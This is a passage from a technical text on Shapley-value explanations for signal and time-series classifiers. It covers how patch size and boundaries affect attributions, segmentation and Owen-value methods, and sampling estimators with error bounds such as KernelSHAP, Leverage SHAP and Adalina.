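In the frequency domain, the two components ring at 2.5 kHz and 3.5 kHz, about four patches apart even at level 5. In the two-dimensional domains, they should fall in neighbouring patches. Each patch still has its own value, but two adjacent blocks of the same colour look like one broad region.

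Patches lose timing detail before frequency detail. At level 4, a time-frequency patch lasts 20 milliseconds and covers two or three impacts of C2, so the explanation can still show which frequency band mattered but not which impact.

Detail is thus lost in steps rather than in proportion to patch size. C1 and C2 stay separate when the envelope patches widen from 5 to 20 Hz, but merge when the patches widen from 40 to 80 Hz. A user who knows the expected fault frequencies can calculate in advance which patch sizes will keep those frequencies in separate patches.

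Grouping also hides detail outside signal processing. Jullum and colleagues divided the inputs of a car-insurance model into three groups and explained the predicted risk of a claim for a single mother of four. The largest increase came from the group "personal information", which they attributed to her long drive to work and the two children who drive. That explanation is plausible, but the group contains 13 inputs, and a single value cannot show which were responsible.

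### Whether larger patches leave the explanation correct

Chen and colleagues conclude that patch size affects an explanation's granularity but not its correctness. This is true in the sense that exact patch values are the correct Shapley values for those patches. However, a patch's value in a coarse explanation need not equal the sum of the values that a finer explanation gives to the parts of that patch.

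A patch's Shapley value and the sum of its samples' Shapley values can have opposite signs. Suppose the samples of patch P, taken individually, lower the output by a total of 0.6, and another term raises it by 1 only when nine particular samples of P and one sample of patch Q are all present. The ten samples share that increase equally, so the values of P's samples sum to 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. When patches are the units, P and Q each get half of the increase, so P's value is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

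| | Patch P | Patch Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed sample values | −0.6 + 0.9 = 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Patch values | −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With samples as players, P counts as evidence for the class and outranks Q. Switching to patches makes P count as weak evidence against the class, and Q appears to account for more than the whole difference, even though both calculations are exact.

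Effects of opposite sign can also cancel inside a patch, even in a model without interactions. If segment B raises the output by 0.3 and segment C lowers it by 0.3, the patch that contains both receives zero, the same as a patch that has no effect on the output. The total is correct, but an engineer who reads zero as "irrelevant" would be wrong about both segments. Interactions can cancel too. If segment A's effect rises by 0.4 when B is present and falls by 0.4 when C is present, the patch that merges B and C shows no interaction with A.

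This problem was unlikely to appear in the simulated Fault 2 recording. The presence of C2 and the absence of C1 both raise the Fault 2 score, so merging them gives a larger positive value and nothing cancels. In the real bearing recordings described earlier, however, the frequency region around 3.3–3.5 kHz contained both positive and negative values, so a patch covering the whole region would show only the net effect.

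Chen and colleagues based their conclusion on plots of the explanation at several patch sizes. The main regions stayed in the expected places for that recording, but the plots are not a direct test, which would add up the fine values inside each coarse patch and compare the sum with the patch's own value. Their similarity scores do not test this either, because they compare different attribution methods at the same patch size. A doctoral thesis by Chen (2025) also reports close agreement with SHAP across patch sizes, on one simulated and two measured datasets. That result supports the approximation method but does not show how coarse and fine explanations compare.

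If a patch's value is close to zero, the user can test for cancellation by splitting the patch in two and repeating the calculation. With 20 patches, the extra patch doubles the computation for exact enumeration but adds only about 5% for permutation sampling. Two large values of opposite sign would reveal cancellation, but two small values would not rule it out, because positive and negative effects may still cancel within each half.

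## Choosing where patches begin and end

Patch values depend on the grouping, so moving a boundary can change an explanation even when the number of patches stays the same. Suppose a classifier responds to an impact that covers ten samples and raises the output by 0.8. A boundary through the impact divides that credit between two patches:

| Position of the boundary | Model needs all ten samples | Each sample adds 0.08 |
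|---|---|---|
| Outside the impact | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| After the fifth sample | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| After the ninth sample | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.72 and 0.08 |

If the model needs all ten samples, the two patches share the credit equally, so a patch with one sample of the impact gets as much as the patch with the other nine. The cut can also change how the patches rank. If a weaker pattern elsewhere adds 0.5 and lies within one patch, that patch ranks below an intact impact but above both parts of a divided one.

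### Equal lengths and sliding windows

The simplest method divides the signal into patches whose lengths differ by at most one sample. For GunPoint's 150 samples and 20 patches, this gives ten patches of seven samples and ten of eight. The method ignores the signal's values, so some boundaries will fall inside patterns by chance. With patches of $k$ samples and a random starting point, the probability of cutting a pattern of $p$ samples is $(p-1)/k$ if the pattern is no longer than a patch. For the ten-sample impact, this probability is 18% with patches of 50 samples and 90% with patches of ten.

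*WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, 2023) calls this method Stationary WindowSHAP and applies it to each channel separately. One of its datasets has 62 clinical variables recorded hourly for 120 hours. With every hour of every variable as a player, the sampling method KernelSHAP took 104 seconds and about 90 GB of memory. Merging ten hours at a time reduced the number of players from 7,440 to 744 and the computing time by 80%.

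Their second variant, Sliding WindowSHAP, avoids relying on one set of boundaries. For a single channel, it works as follows:

1. Place a window on the signal. Everything inside it is one player and everything outside it is the other.
2. Compute the Shapley value of the inside player and spread it evenly over the samples in the window.
3. Move the window along by a fixed step and repeat.
4. Give each sample the average of the values it received from all the windows that contain it.

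A 2,000-sample signal with a 100-sample window and a step of 50 has 39 window positions. Each position needs two new coalition values, and all positions share the empty and full coalitions, so the total is 80. A window that contains the whole impact receives 0.8 and one that cuts it receives 0.4, so the result does not depend on a single boundary. But each position is a separate calculation, and the averaged values may not add up to the difference the explanation is supposed to divide. With several channels, each channel has its own inside and outside player, so 62 channels would have 124 players and again require sampling.

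### Change-point detection

A change point is a moment at which the statistical behaviour of a signal shifts, for instance when its average level or variability changes. Placing boundaries at change points should keep similar samples together. Papadeas and colleagues tested whether this improves explanations by comparing equal lengths with seven algorithms:

| Method | How it places boundaries |
|---|---|
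| Equal length | Divides the series into nearly equal parts |
| ClaSP | Trains a classifier at each possible split to tell the left side from the right, and picks the splits where it does best |
| Information gain | Works from the top down, adding the boundary that most reduces entropy, a measure of disorder |
| Greedy Gaussian | Treats each segment as draws from a normal distribution and searches for the best fit |
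| NNSegment | Finds the closest match for each short window and places a boundary where adjacent windows have different matches |
| Binary segmentation | Splits at the strongest change, then repeats within each part |
| Bottom-up | Starts with many short segments and merges neighbours step by step |
| Kernel change-point detection | Transforms the series so that changes appear as shifts in the average |

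The comparison covered the five datasets described earlier (GunPoint, MilitaryPress, UWAVE, EOG and Kepler light curves) and four classifiers. QUANT computes quantiles over stretches of the series and passes them to an ensemble of trees. MiniRocket slides many small filters along the series and passes each filter's share of positive responses to a linear classifier. ResNet is a deep convolutional network. The random forest treats the samples as unrelated columns of a table.

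Papadeas and colleagues scored the explanations with two measures. InterpretTime replaces a growing share of the samples that have positive attributions, starting with the highest, and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. AUC Difference replaces samples in order of absolute attribution with those of an average signal from a contrasting class, then also runs the process in reverse. If the explanation is good, the probability falls quickly during the replacement and recovers quickly during the reversal.

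For most pairings of dataset and classifier, the choice of segmentation made almost no difference to the scores. Equal-length segments usually did at least as well as those from the other methods and took no computation, so Papadeas and colleagues recommend them. The differences were small partly because the algorithms often produced segments very similar to equal-length ones, so on most of the datasets no method had much chance to stand out.

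The exception was the Kepler light curves, which binary segmentation, information gain and greedy Gaussian segmentation divided into a mixture of very long and very short segments. For ResNet, the ranking depended on how InterpretTime replaced the samples. These three methods scored worse than the others when it inserted random noise and the Shapley calculation used a background of zeros, but better when it inserted the overall average, especially with an average signal as the background. Papadeas and colleagues suggest that the averages of very short segments can lie far from the overall average, so replacing those segments changes the signal more. AUC Difference gave most methods similar scores on the same data, with greedy Gaussian and NNSegment slightly ahead when the background was zero. The Kepler results are therefore weak evidence for uneven segments. Dividing each segment's value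 by its length also raised the scores of uneven segmentations.

Papadeas and colleagues also conclude that the number of segments matters more than the method. Their charts compare methods, backgrounds and replacement values but not numbers of segments, so readers cannot check the size of that effect. Skandali (2026) provides more direct evidence in *From Local to Global Explainability in Time Series Classification*. The table shows faithfulness scores for TSHAP, a Shapley method with sliding windows, at four window lengths. Higher scores are better.

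| Dataset | 1% of the signal | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Coffee | −0.02 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| GunPoint, male versus female | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The best patch length differed between datasets, and a poor choice removed nearly all of the measured faithfulness. Skandali also varied the number of change points in LIMESegment, a related method that fits a linear model to altered signals. In two examples, changing this number produced top-ranked segments that did not overlap.

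To avoid fixing the number in advance, Skandali uses an algorithm called PELT, which chooses the boundaries that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m+1} C(\text{segment } j)+\beta m$$

Here $m$ is the number of change points, $C$ measures how much the samples in a segment vary, and $\beta$ is the penalty for each boundary. A new boundary is worthwhile only if it reduces the sum of $C$ over all segments by more than $\beta$. The user still has to choose $\beta$, which indirectly controls the number of segments.

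A more basic limitation is that change-point algorithms use only the signal, not the model. A bearing fault may produce the same impacts throughout the signal, with no lasting shift to detect, and a large shift may not affect the prediction. *ShapeX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead learns short patterns that help distinguish the classes and draws segments around them. Replacing those segments with equal-length ones lowered its scores on two single-channel datasets, so equal lengths are not always best. However, learning the patterns requires a separate training stage.

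### Groups of channels crossed with time segments

A signal with several channels also needs boundaries between channels, which the user can fix in advance. *ShaTS* (2025), a method for industrial monitoring, can treat each sensor or actuator as one player for the whole time window, so a longer window adds no players. In a test with windows of up to 60 time steps, it stayed fast enough for real-time use, while computing a SHAP value for every reading and summing the values by sensor soon became too slow.

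*GroupSegment-SHAP*, by Kim and Park, derives both kinds of boundary from data. It first groups channels that depend on one another, using the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. For each channel, the program calculates how similar every pair of observations is. Two channels score highly if pairs that are similar in one also tend to be similar in the other, even if the relationship between the channels is not linear. A clustering algorithm then uses these scores to form the groups. The program groups the channels once, using up to 3,000 observations from the training data.

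The program next divides time separately for each group of channels. At every possible split, it compares the observations on the left ($L$) with those on the right ($R$):

$$\text{MMD}^2=\bar k_{LL}+\bar k_{RR}-2\,\bar k_{LR}$$

Each $\bar k$ is an average similarity within the left side, within the right side or between the two. The maximum mean discrepancy combines these averages and is large when observations resemble others on their own side more than those on the other side. If the best split's discrepancy exceeds a threshold, the program cuts there and searches each part again. It sets the threshold by shuffling the observations 50 times. Each player is then one group of channels during one of that group's time segments.

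Kim and Park tested the method on recordings of human activity, electrical transformer load, electrocardiograms (ECGs) and share prices. They measured faithfulness by replacing the most important values with channel averages and recording the increase in prediction error. Scores can be compared only within a row.

| Data | Individual values | Average players | Best of five other methods | GroupSegment-SHAP |
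|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity | 1,152 | 36 | 3.453 | 3.955 |
| Electrical load | 672 | 24 | 24.411 | 26.524 |
| ECG | 12,000 | 32 | 0.132 | 0.171 |
| Share prices | 220 | 12 | 3.70 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.94 × 10⁻⁵ |

GroupSegment-SHAP outscored the best alternative by 9% to 61%, and the difference was statistically significant on all four datasets. These results are for a recurrent network, but the method also scored highest with two other network designs.

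Kim and Park tested GroupSegment-SHAP on artificial series with 12 channels and 100 time steps, in which one or two known blocks of channels and time determined the output. They scored each method by the overlap between the values it highlighted and the true blocks, divided by the total area the two covered together. GroupSegment-SHAP averaged 0.403, 24.4% higher than the 0.324 of SequenceSHAP, the next best method. Kim and Park acknowledge that the test may favour their method because the true patterns have the same form as its players. When they measured overlap in whole players instead of single values, GroupSegment-SHAP's lead was smaller, at 0.538 to 0.503.

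GroupSegment-SHAP's speed relative to other methods depends on the data. On the electrical-load data, it was on average 3.38 times as fast as TimeSHAP, which treats time steps as players, and about as fast as WindowSHAP and TSHAP. On the ECGs, it took 2.4 seconds per explanation, compared with 30 seconds for TimeSHAP and 0.25 seconds for WindowSHAP. Much of the gap with WindowSHAP probably comes from the search for time segments, because the program repeats it for every signal it explains and the ECGs have 1,000 time steps.

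### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Papadeas and colleagues found little benefit from data-based boundaries, while Kim and Park found a consistent one. An experiment on the electrical-load data helps to explain why. Kim and Park switched each part of their method off in turn, replacing the shift-based segments with the same number of fixed windows. The faithfulness scores were:

| | Shift-based segments | Fixed windows |
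|---|---|---|
| Grouped channels | 25.86 | 23.25 |
| Separate channels | 18.15 | 20.79 |

With separate channels, fixed windows did better than shift-based segments, which agrees with Papadeas and colleagues. Shift-based segments helped only when combined with channel groups, raising the score by 11%. Papadeas and colleagues tested eight methods, none of which groups channels by dependence. Having several channels doesn't by itself explain the difference, because three of their five datasets also have several. The comparison between rows is less clear because grouping also reduced the average number of players from 41 to 24.

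The studies also differ in their measures and in the alternatives they compared. Kim and Park replaced missing values with channel averages both when computing the attributions and when testing them, whereas Papadeas and colleagues tried several replacements and found that the choice could reverse a ranking. Kim and Park compared complete explanation methods that differed in the kind and number of players, and did not include the seven change-point algorithms.

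For a single-channel recording, patches of equal length are a sensible default, and trying several patch sizes is likely to be more useful than trying several algorithms. For related channels, a user should test channel groups before working on time boundaries.

### Splitting only the important windows

Another approach starts with large patches and divides only those that seem to matter. Nayebi and colleagues call their version Dynamic WindowSHAP:

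1. Treat the whole series as one window.
2. Compute the Shapley value of every window.
3. Cut each window whose value exceeds a threshold in half.
4. Repeat until no value exceeds the threshold or the number of windows reaches a limit.

Splitting only the windows that matter can greatly reduce the computation if the evidence is in one place. Suppose all the evidence in a 2,000-sample recording lies within one thirty-second of its length, about 62 samples. Each round splits only the window that contains this stretch, so five splits produce six windows. Six players form 64 coalitions, which include every coalition from the earlier rounds, so the entire search takes 64 coalition values. Equal patches of 62 or 63 samples would mean 32 players and 4.3 billion coalition values. With 15 background signals and 800 evaluations a second, the search would take about one second, while equal patches would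 take about two and a half years. If the evidence is spread throughout the recording, however, most windows keep splitting and the advantage disappears.

Nayebi and colleagues tested all three variants on three clinical datasets, explaining 50 predictions from each. They altered the samples that each method ranked highest and measured the increase in prediction error. On recordings of brain-injury patients' vital signs, the increase was more than twice as large for WindowSHAP as for KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP. On the patients' hospital records, WindowSHAP and TimeSHAP did not differ significantly, and on intensive-care data KernelSHAP did slightly better on one of two measures.

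A fixed splitting threshold such as 0.01 may be too low for one signal and too high for another, because the window values add up to a total that varies between signals. Nayebi and colleagues suggest calculating the threshold from the model's output instead. Their published algorithm also splits only windows with large positive values, so a user who wants detail about evidence against the class would need to compare absolute values with the threshold.

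Cancellation is harder to fix, because the algorithm never splits a window whose positive and negative effects add up to nearly zero. Nayebi and colleagues treat such cancellation as a sign that the window is unimportant. This is reasonable if the sample values are mostly noise, but not if the opposing effects are real. Splitting every window once would catch some of these cases.

Splitting a window can also change the values of other windows, just as merging segments B and C changed the value of A, so a window below the threshold in one round may exceed it in the next.

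### The Owen value

The Owen value, which Hertel and colleagues used to explain SHAPformer's forecasts, avoids this side effect by settling each group's share before dividing it among the members. Rozemberczki and colleagues describe it as a Shapley value that counts only the joining orders in which members of the same group follow one another. If B and C form a group in the bearing recording, the orders B, A, C and C, A, B drop out because A comes between them. Four orders remain:

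| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| A, C, B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Average (Owen value)** | **0.450** | **0.325** | **0.025** |

The values of B and C add up to 0.350, the value of the merged patch BC. A's value is still 0.450, as it was when B and C were one patch. An engineer can therefore split a patch to examine it in more detail without changing the values of the other patches.

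For groups $G_1,\dots,G_m$, the Owen value of a player $i$ in group $G_j$ is

$$\Omega_i=\sum_{H\not\ni j}\ \sum_{S\subseteq G_j\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{m\binom{m-1}{|H|}}\cdot\frac{1}{|G_j|\binom{|G_j|-1}{|S|}}\left[v(Q_H\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(Q_H\cup S)\right]$$

where $H$ is a selection of the other groups and $Q_H$ contains all their members. The two fractions are Shapley weights, one for the order of the groups and one for the order within the player's own group.

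Other groups are always wholly present or wholly absent, so the calculation can skip most coalitions. The appendix to *ShapBPT* (2026), a study of image explanations, gives an example with six players in groups of two, three and one. A player in the group of two needs eight marginal contributions instead of 32. In general, $m$ groups of $t$ patches require

$$2^m+m\,2^{m-1}(2^t-2)$$

coalition values. The first term counts the coalitions made of whole groups. The second counts those that include only part of one group, while each of the remaining $m-1$ groups is either in or out.

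The recording with two patches per 10-millisecond impact period had 40 patches, and computing their exact Shapley values would have taken about 650 years. Dividing the patches into five groups of eight reduces the number of coalition values from 1.1 trillion to 20,352. With the same background and speed, computing exact Owen values takes just over six minutes.

Owen values differ from the Shapley values of the 40 patches and do not approximate them with a known error. The Owen value splits each interaction term equally among the groups it touches, then splits each group's share equally among the term's patches in that group. Suppose a pattern contributes 0.8 only when all three of its patches are present, and two of those patches are in one group and the third is in the next. The Shapley value gives each patch 0.267, while the Owen value gives 0.2 to each of the two patches in the same group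 and 0.4 to the third. The boundary between groups can therefore distort the ranking even if the patches are small.

### Building the hierarchy from the data

Groups can contain smaller groups, and repeated halving produces a tree. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, compute Owen values on such a tree with a simple recursion. When a region $T$ consists of two halves $T_1$ and $T_2$, the value of a player in $T_1$ is the average of two cases, one with $T_2$ already present and one with $T_2$ absent:

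$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of players already present. When a region is not divided further, the program calculates its marginal contribution and spreads it evenly over its pixels. A balanced tree with $d$ levels of splits has $2^d$ patches and takes on the order of $4^d$ evaluations, so the number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of patches. For 32 patches, that is on the order of $4^5 = 1{,}024$ evaluations, compared with 4.3 billion coalitions for exact Shapley values.

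At each step, the program splits the region with the largest total value, and it stops after a fixed number of model evaluations. It is more efficient when fewer cuts are needed to isolate the relevant object. SHAP's method for images halves rectangles along their longest side, so a cut may go through the object. ShapBPT builds its tree from the image, starting with single pixels and repeatedly merging the two adjacent regions with the lowest score, which is based on their combined colour range, area and perimeter. Its cuts therefore tend to follow visible edges.

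Rashid and colleagues compared the two kinds of tree in seven experiments, including classifying photographs, detecting objects and finding defects in hazelnuts. The image-based tree did better overall, both at matching the outlines of objects and at identifying pixels that changed the output. With only 100 model evaluations, it outperformed most other methods. Twenty people also ranked four kinds of explanation by how well each helped them understand a prediction. They ranked ShapBPT, which uses the image-based tree, first in 51% of cases and the rectangular version first in 6%. However, people may simply prefer maps with neat outlines, and a model does not always rely on the object that a person would outline.

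These results favour data-based boundaries more strongly than the time-series comparison did, probably because objects in photographs usually have visible edges, while the relevant part of a vibration recording may not. A similar tree for signals would merge neighbouring stretches with similar levels and variability, much like bottom-up segmentation, which had no clear advantage over patches of equal length.

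### Boundaries that differ between signals

Explanations are harder to compare when patch boundaries depend on the signal being explained. *GroupSegment-SHAP* keeps its channel groups fixed but divides time separately for each signal. In one of its examples, a network predicts the next day's return on the S&P 500 share index. Before a sharp fall, the most influential player was a pair of moving averages over the last seven trading days, with a value of −0.009. In a calm period, it was the same pair over the last ten days, with a value of −0.008. The totals are similar, but the average per day is about 60% larger before the fall. Neither comparison is clearly right, because the two values cover periods of different lengths.

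The same problem affects averages over many recordings. If segment 4 covers a different interval in each recording, its average attribution has no clear meaning. Dynamic WindowSHAP and ShapBPT split according to the attributions, so they can also produce different boundaries for different models. Some of the difference between two models' maps may then come from the patches rather than from what the models use.

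Patches are easier to compare across signals when every signal has the same patch boundaries. Equal-length patches meet this condition automatically. Skandali offers two alternatives that set shared boundaries from the data, either by taking a vote across the individual signals or by treating all the signals as channels of one series and finding change points for the whole set. Both require signals that line up in time, such as gesture recordings that all begin with the same movement. Vibration recordings usually begin at an arbitrary point in the machine's rotation, so even equal-length patches cover different parts of the cycle in each recording. Patches with fixed frequency limits are easier to compare, as long as the machine runs at a constant speed.

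## Estimating Shapley values by sampling, with error bounds

Useful explanations often need more patches than exact enumeration can handle. Sampling methods estimate the patches' Shapley values from a random sample of coalitions, and the estimates approach the exact values as the sample grows. For several of these methods, proofs establish how many model evaluations are enough to reach a given accuracy with high probability, though an unlucky sample can still miss it.

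### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling averages marginal contributions over randomly drawn joining orders. In this version, the program also draws one random background signal for each order. It runs the model on that signal and again after switching each player to its actual value, which takes $d+1$ evaluations. The last evaluation always uses the complete recording, so the program can reuse its output, and $m$ orders take $md+1$ evaluations regardless of the size of the background data. A player's Shapley value is its marginal contribution averaged over all orders and all background signals, so one background signal per order gives an unbiased estimate. The earlier timings for permutation sampling assumed 15 background signals for every coalition, which makes the estimate from each order less noisy but takes 15 times as many evaluations.

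Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of orders needed. It limits how far an average of $m$ independent draws is likely to fall from its expected value, using only the range of the draws. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, marginal contributions lie between −1 and 1, and the inequality becomes

$$P\left(|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$$

where $\hat\phi_i$ is the estimate for player $i$. The probability that at least one of $d$ players has an error this large is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, $2d\,e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. This step is called a union bound. Setting the sum equal to an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

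$$m=\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, every estimate is within 0.05 of the exact value with a probability of at least 95%:

| Players | Orders | Model evaluations | Time at 800 evaluations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 patches | 5,348 | 107,000 | 2.2 minutes |
| 2,000 samples | 9,032 | 18 million | 6.3 hours |

For 20 patches, exact enumeration takes 1.05 million evaluations with one background signal and 15.7 million with 15 background signals. The number of sampled orders needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of players, so patches save evaluations mainly by making each order shorter.

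### Why a fixed tolerance stops being useful

An error of 0.05 may be acceptable for a patch but is far too large for a single sample. The Shapley values for the bearing recording sum to 0.8, which averages 0.04 for each of 20 patches but only 0.0004 for each of 2,000 samples. The tolerance is 125 times the average sample's share. If every sample's true value were within 0.05 of zero, an explanation that assigned zero to every sample would meet the guarantee without running the model.

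A tolerance of half the average share would be more informative, but it has to shrink as the number of players grows:

| Players | Tolerance | Model evaluations | Time at 800 evaluations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 patches | 0.02 | 668,000 | 14 minutes |
| 2,000 samples | 0.0002 | 1.1 trillion | 45 years |

Because the number of orders depends on $1/\varepsilon^2$, the number of evaluations now grows slightly faster than $d^3$.

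These figures are pessimistic, since Hoeffding's inequality allows for marginal contributions that swing across their whole range. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, give a more practical estimate. The errors of permutation sampling approach a normal distribution, so an approximate 95% interval for player $i$ is

$$\hat\phi_i\pm 1.96\,\frac{s_i}{\sqrt m}$$

where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the player's marginal contributions. In the bearing example, $s_i$ is 0.236 for segment A. After 100 orders, the interval is about ±0.05, while Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound over the three segments guarantees only ±0.31. A user can compute $s_i$ from the orders already drawn and stop when the intervals are narrow enough.

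The interval can be misleading when a player matters only in rare circumstances. Suppose an interaction term requires 100 samples. A given sample then makes a difference only if it joins last of the 100, which happens in one order out of 100. After 50 orders, there is a 61% chance that all its recorded contributions are zero. The observed standard deviation is then zero, so the interval has zero width even though the estimate is wrong.

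### KernelSHAP: Shapley values from a regression

In permutation sampling, each output contributes to the estimates of at most two players. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP, uses each output to estimate every player's value at once. It relies on the fact that Shapley values are also the solution of a weighted regression. They are the numbers $x_1,\dots,x_d$ that minimise

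$$\sum_{0<|S|<d} w(|S|)\left(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}x_i\right)^2,\qquad w(s)=\frac{1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

and add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. The regression approximates the coalition values as if every player added a fixed amount, regardless of the other players present.

With three players, all six weights are equal:

| Coalition | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
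| Increase over the empty coalition | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Sum of members' Shapley values | 0.433 | 0.333 | 0.033 | 0.767 | 0.467 | 0.367 |

The fit is poor because A and B interact strongly, but no other three numbers that add up to 0.8 have a smaller sum of squared differences.

The full regression requires the value of every coalition, so KernelSHAP fits the regression to a random sample of coalitions instead. It chooses coalitions with probability proportional to $w$, which favours very small and very large ones. Solving the regression takes on the order of $md^2$ steps for $m$ coalitions, which is usually much less work than running a neural network $m$ times.

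Mayer and Wüthrich compared KernelSHAP with permutation sampling on an artificial problem with ten players. Permutation sampling was more accurate for the same number of random draws, but each draw required ten times as many evaluations. After they adjusted for this, KernelSHAP was more accurate.

If the model is a sum of separate functions, each with its own group of players, permutation sampling gives the correct total for every group from even a single joining order. The marginal contributions of a group's members add up to the group's whole effect in any order. KernelSHAP lacks this advantage. When a network responds to several stretches of a signal independently, a few orders may be enough to locate the important stretches, but reliable values within them take many more.

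### Leverage-score sampling

KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities are a reasonable guess rather than the result of a proof. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, replace them with leverage scores, which measure how much a single observation can influence a regression. If $A$ is the regression matrix, with one row $a_S$ for each coalition, the leverage score of that row is

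$$\ell_S=a_S\,(A^\top A)^{+}a_S^\top$$

where $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse, a form of matrix inverse that always exists. A row has a high score if few other rows carry similar information.

Calculating the scores directly would require going through all $2^d$ rows. Musco and Witter avoid this by proving that a coalition's score is proportional to $1/\binom{d}{|S|}$. Their method, Leverage SHAP, therefore draws a size between 1 and $d-1$, with every size equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size.

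For 20 players, the two methods and a compromise between them choose sizes with these probabilities:

| Probability of size $s$ proportional to | Size 1 or 19 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $1/(s(d-s))$, used by KernelSHAP | 30% | 2.8% |
| $1/\sqrt{s(d-s)}$, the compromise | 18% | 4.0% |
| A constant, used by Leverage SHAP | 11% | 5.3% |

Leverage SHAP needs on the order of $d\ln(d/\delta)+d/(\varepsilon\delta)$ coalition values to guarantee, with probability $1-\delta$, that the weighted sum of squared differences for its estimates is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the smallest possible sum. Because $\varepsilon$ refers to the quality of the fit and not to the error in an attribution, the guarantee allows larger errors when strong interactions between players make even the best fit poor. When the players barely interact, the smallest possible sum is close to zero, so the estimates must be very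 accurate.

In experiments on eight datasets, Leverage SHAP roughly halved the error of the SHAP library's optimised KernelSHAP. The improvement was especially large when there were many players relative to the number of evaluations, and when the coalition values were noisy. Both conditions are likely for long signals, where users often keep the background small to save time.

### Bounding the total error

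The bound for permutation sampling applies to each player separately. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) instead bounds the total error, the square root of the sum of the players' squared errors. If the total error is below 0.05, every player's error is too.

Their basic estimator draws a coalition size $s$ with probability $q_s$, then a random coalition of that size, and repeats this $m$ times:

$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{v(N)-v(\varnothing)}{d}+\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}\frac{v(S_t)}{q_{|S_t|}}\,c_i(S_t)$$

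Here $c_i(S)$ is $1/|S|$ if player $i$ is in the coalition and $-1/(d-|S|)$ otherwise. Every player's estimate starts as an equal share of the total. Each sampled output then adds to the estimates of players in the coalition and subtracts from those of the others. The estimator is a version of *unbiased KernelSHAP*, which replaces the fitted regression with a simple average. Li and colleagues prove that the compromise distribution in the table above minimises their bound.

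If no output exceeds $C$ in absolute value, the total error stays below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

$$\frac{4dD^*C^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

coalition values, provided that $\varepsilon$ is not too large. For the Shapley value, the factor $D^*$ is

$$D^*=\left(\sum_{s=1}^{d-1}\frac{1}{\sqrt{s(d-s)}}\right)^2$$

Substituting $s=xd$ turns each term into $\frac1d\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{x(1-x)}}$. As $d$ grows, the sum approaches the integral of $1/\sqrt{x(1-x)}$ from 0 to 1, which equals $\pi$, so $D^*$ approaches $\pi^2$, or about 9.87. Because $D^*$ rises only from 6.18 for 20 players to 9.46 for 2,000, the bound grows almost in proportion to the number of players.

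For probabilities, $C$ is 1. Subtracting 0.5 from every output leaves the Shapley values unchanged but reduces $C$ to 0.5, which cuts the bound to a quarter. The table shows how many evaluations guarantee a total error below 0.05 with 95% probability, using this adjustment and one randomly drawn background signal for each coalition or joining order.

| Method | 20 players | 2,000 players |
|---|---|---|
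| Permutation sampling, with Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound | 2.1 million | 36 billion |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP, with the compromise distribution | 182,000 | 28 million |
| Adalina | 2.0 million | 299 million |

The figure for permutation sampling is so high partly because the union bound requires each of the 2,000 errors to be tiny, and partly because the figure covers models whose output jumps between 0 and 1 whenever a player joins. If no player ever lowers the output, the marginal contributions in an order cannot sum to more than 1. The inequality that Li and colleagues use for the total error then gives about 12 million evaluations for 2,000 players, fewer than for unbiased KernelSHAP. The bounds alone therefore do not show which method is better for a particular model.

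If the total error across 2,000 samples is 0.05, the typical error per sample is 0.05/√2,000 ≈ 0.0011. This is much smaller than an error of 0.05 for each sample, but still nearly three times the average share of 0.0004.

### Adalina and its competitors

Adalina subtracts the running average of the sampled outputs from each output, which can make its estimates much less noisy than the basic estimator's. If the outputs average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, this lowers their mean square from 0.26 to 0.01, and the leading part of the mean squared error falls by the same factor of 26. Li and colleagues prove that Adalina's error approaches the error from subtracting the best possible constant.

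Its worst-case bound is nevertheless looser, at $\frac{36dD^*C^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac4\delta$, because the running average makes the sampled terms depend on one another. For 20 patches and a total error of 0.05, the bound exceeds the number of evaluations needed for exact enumeration with a single background signal. That many evaluations are sufficient in the worst case, but a typical model may need far fewer.

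Adalina also has to store only a few numbers per player. OFA, short for "one-for-all", keeps separate averages for each player and coalition size. The table compares the methods, leaving out constant factors:

| Method | Coalition values needed | Memory | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFA | $(d/\varepsilon^2)\ln(d/\delta)$ | $d^2$ | Total error below $\varepsilon$, proved player by player |
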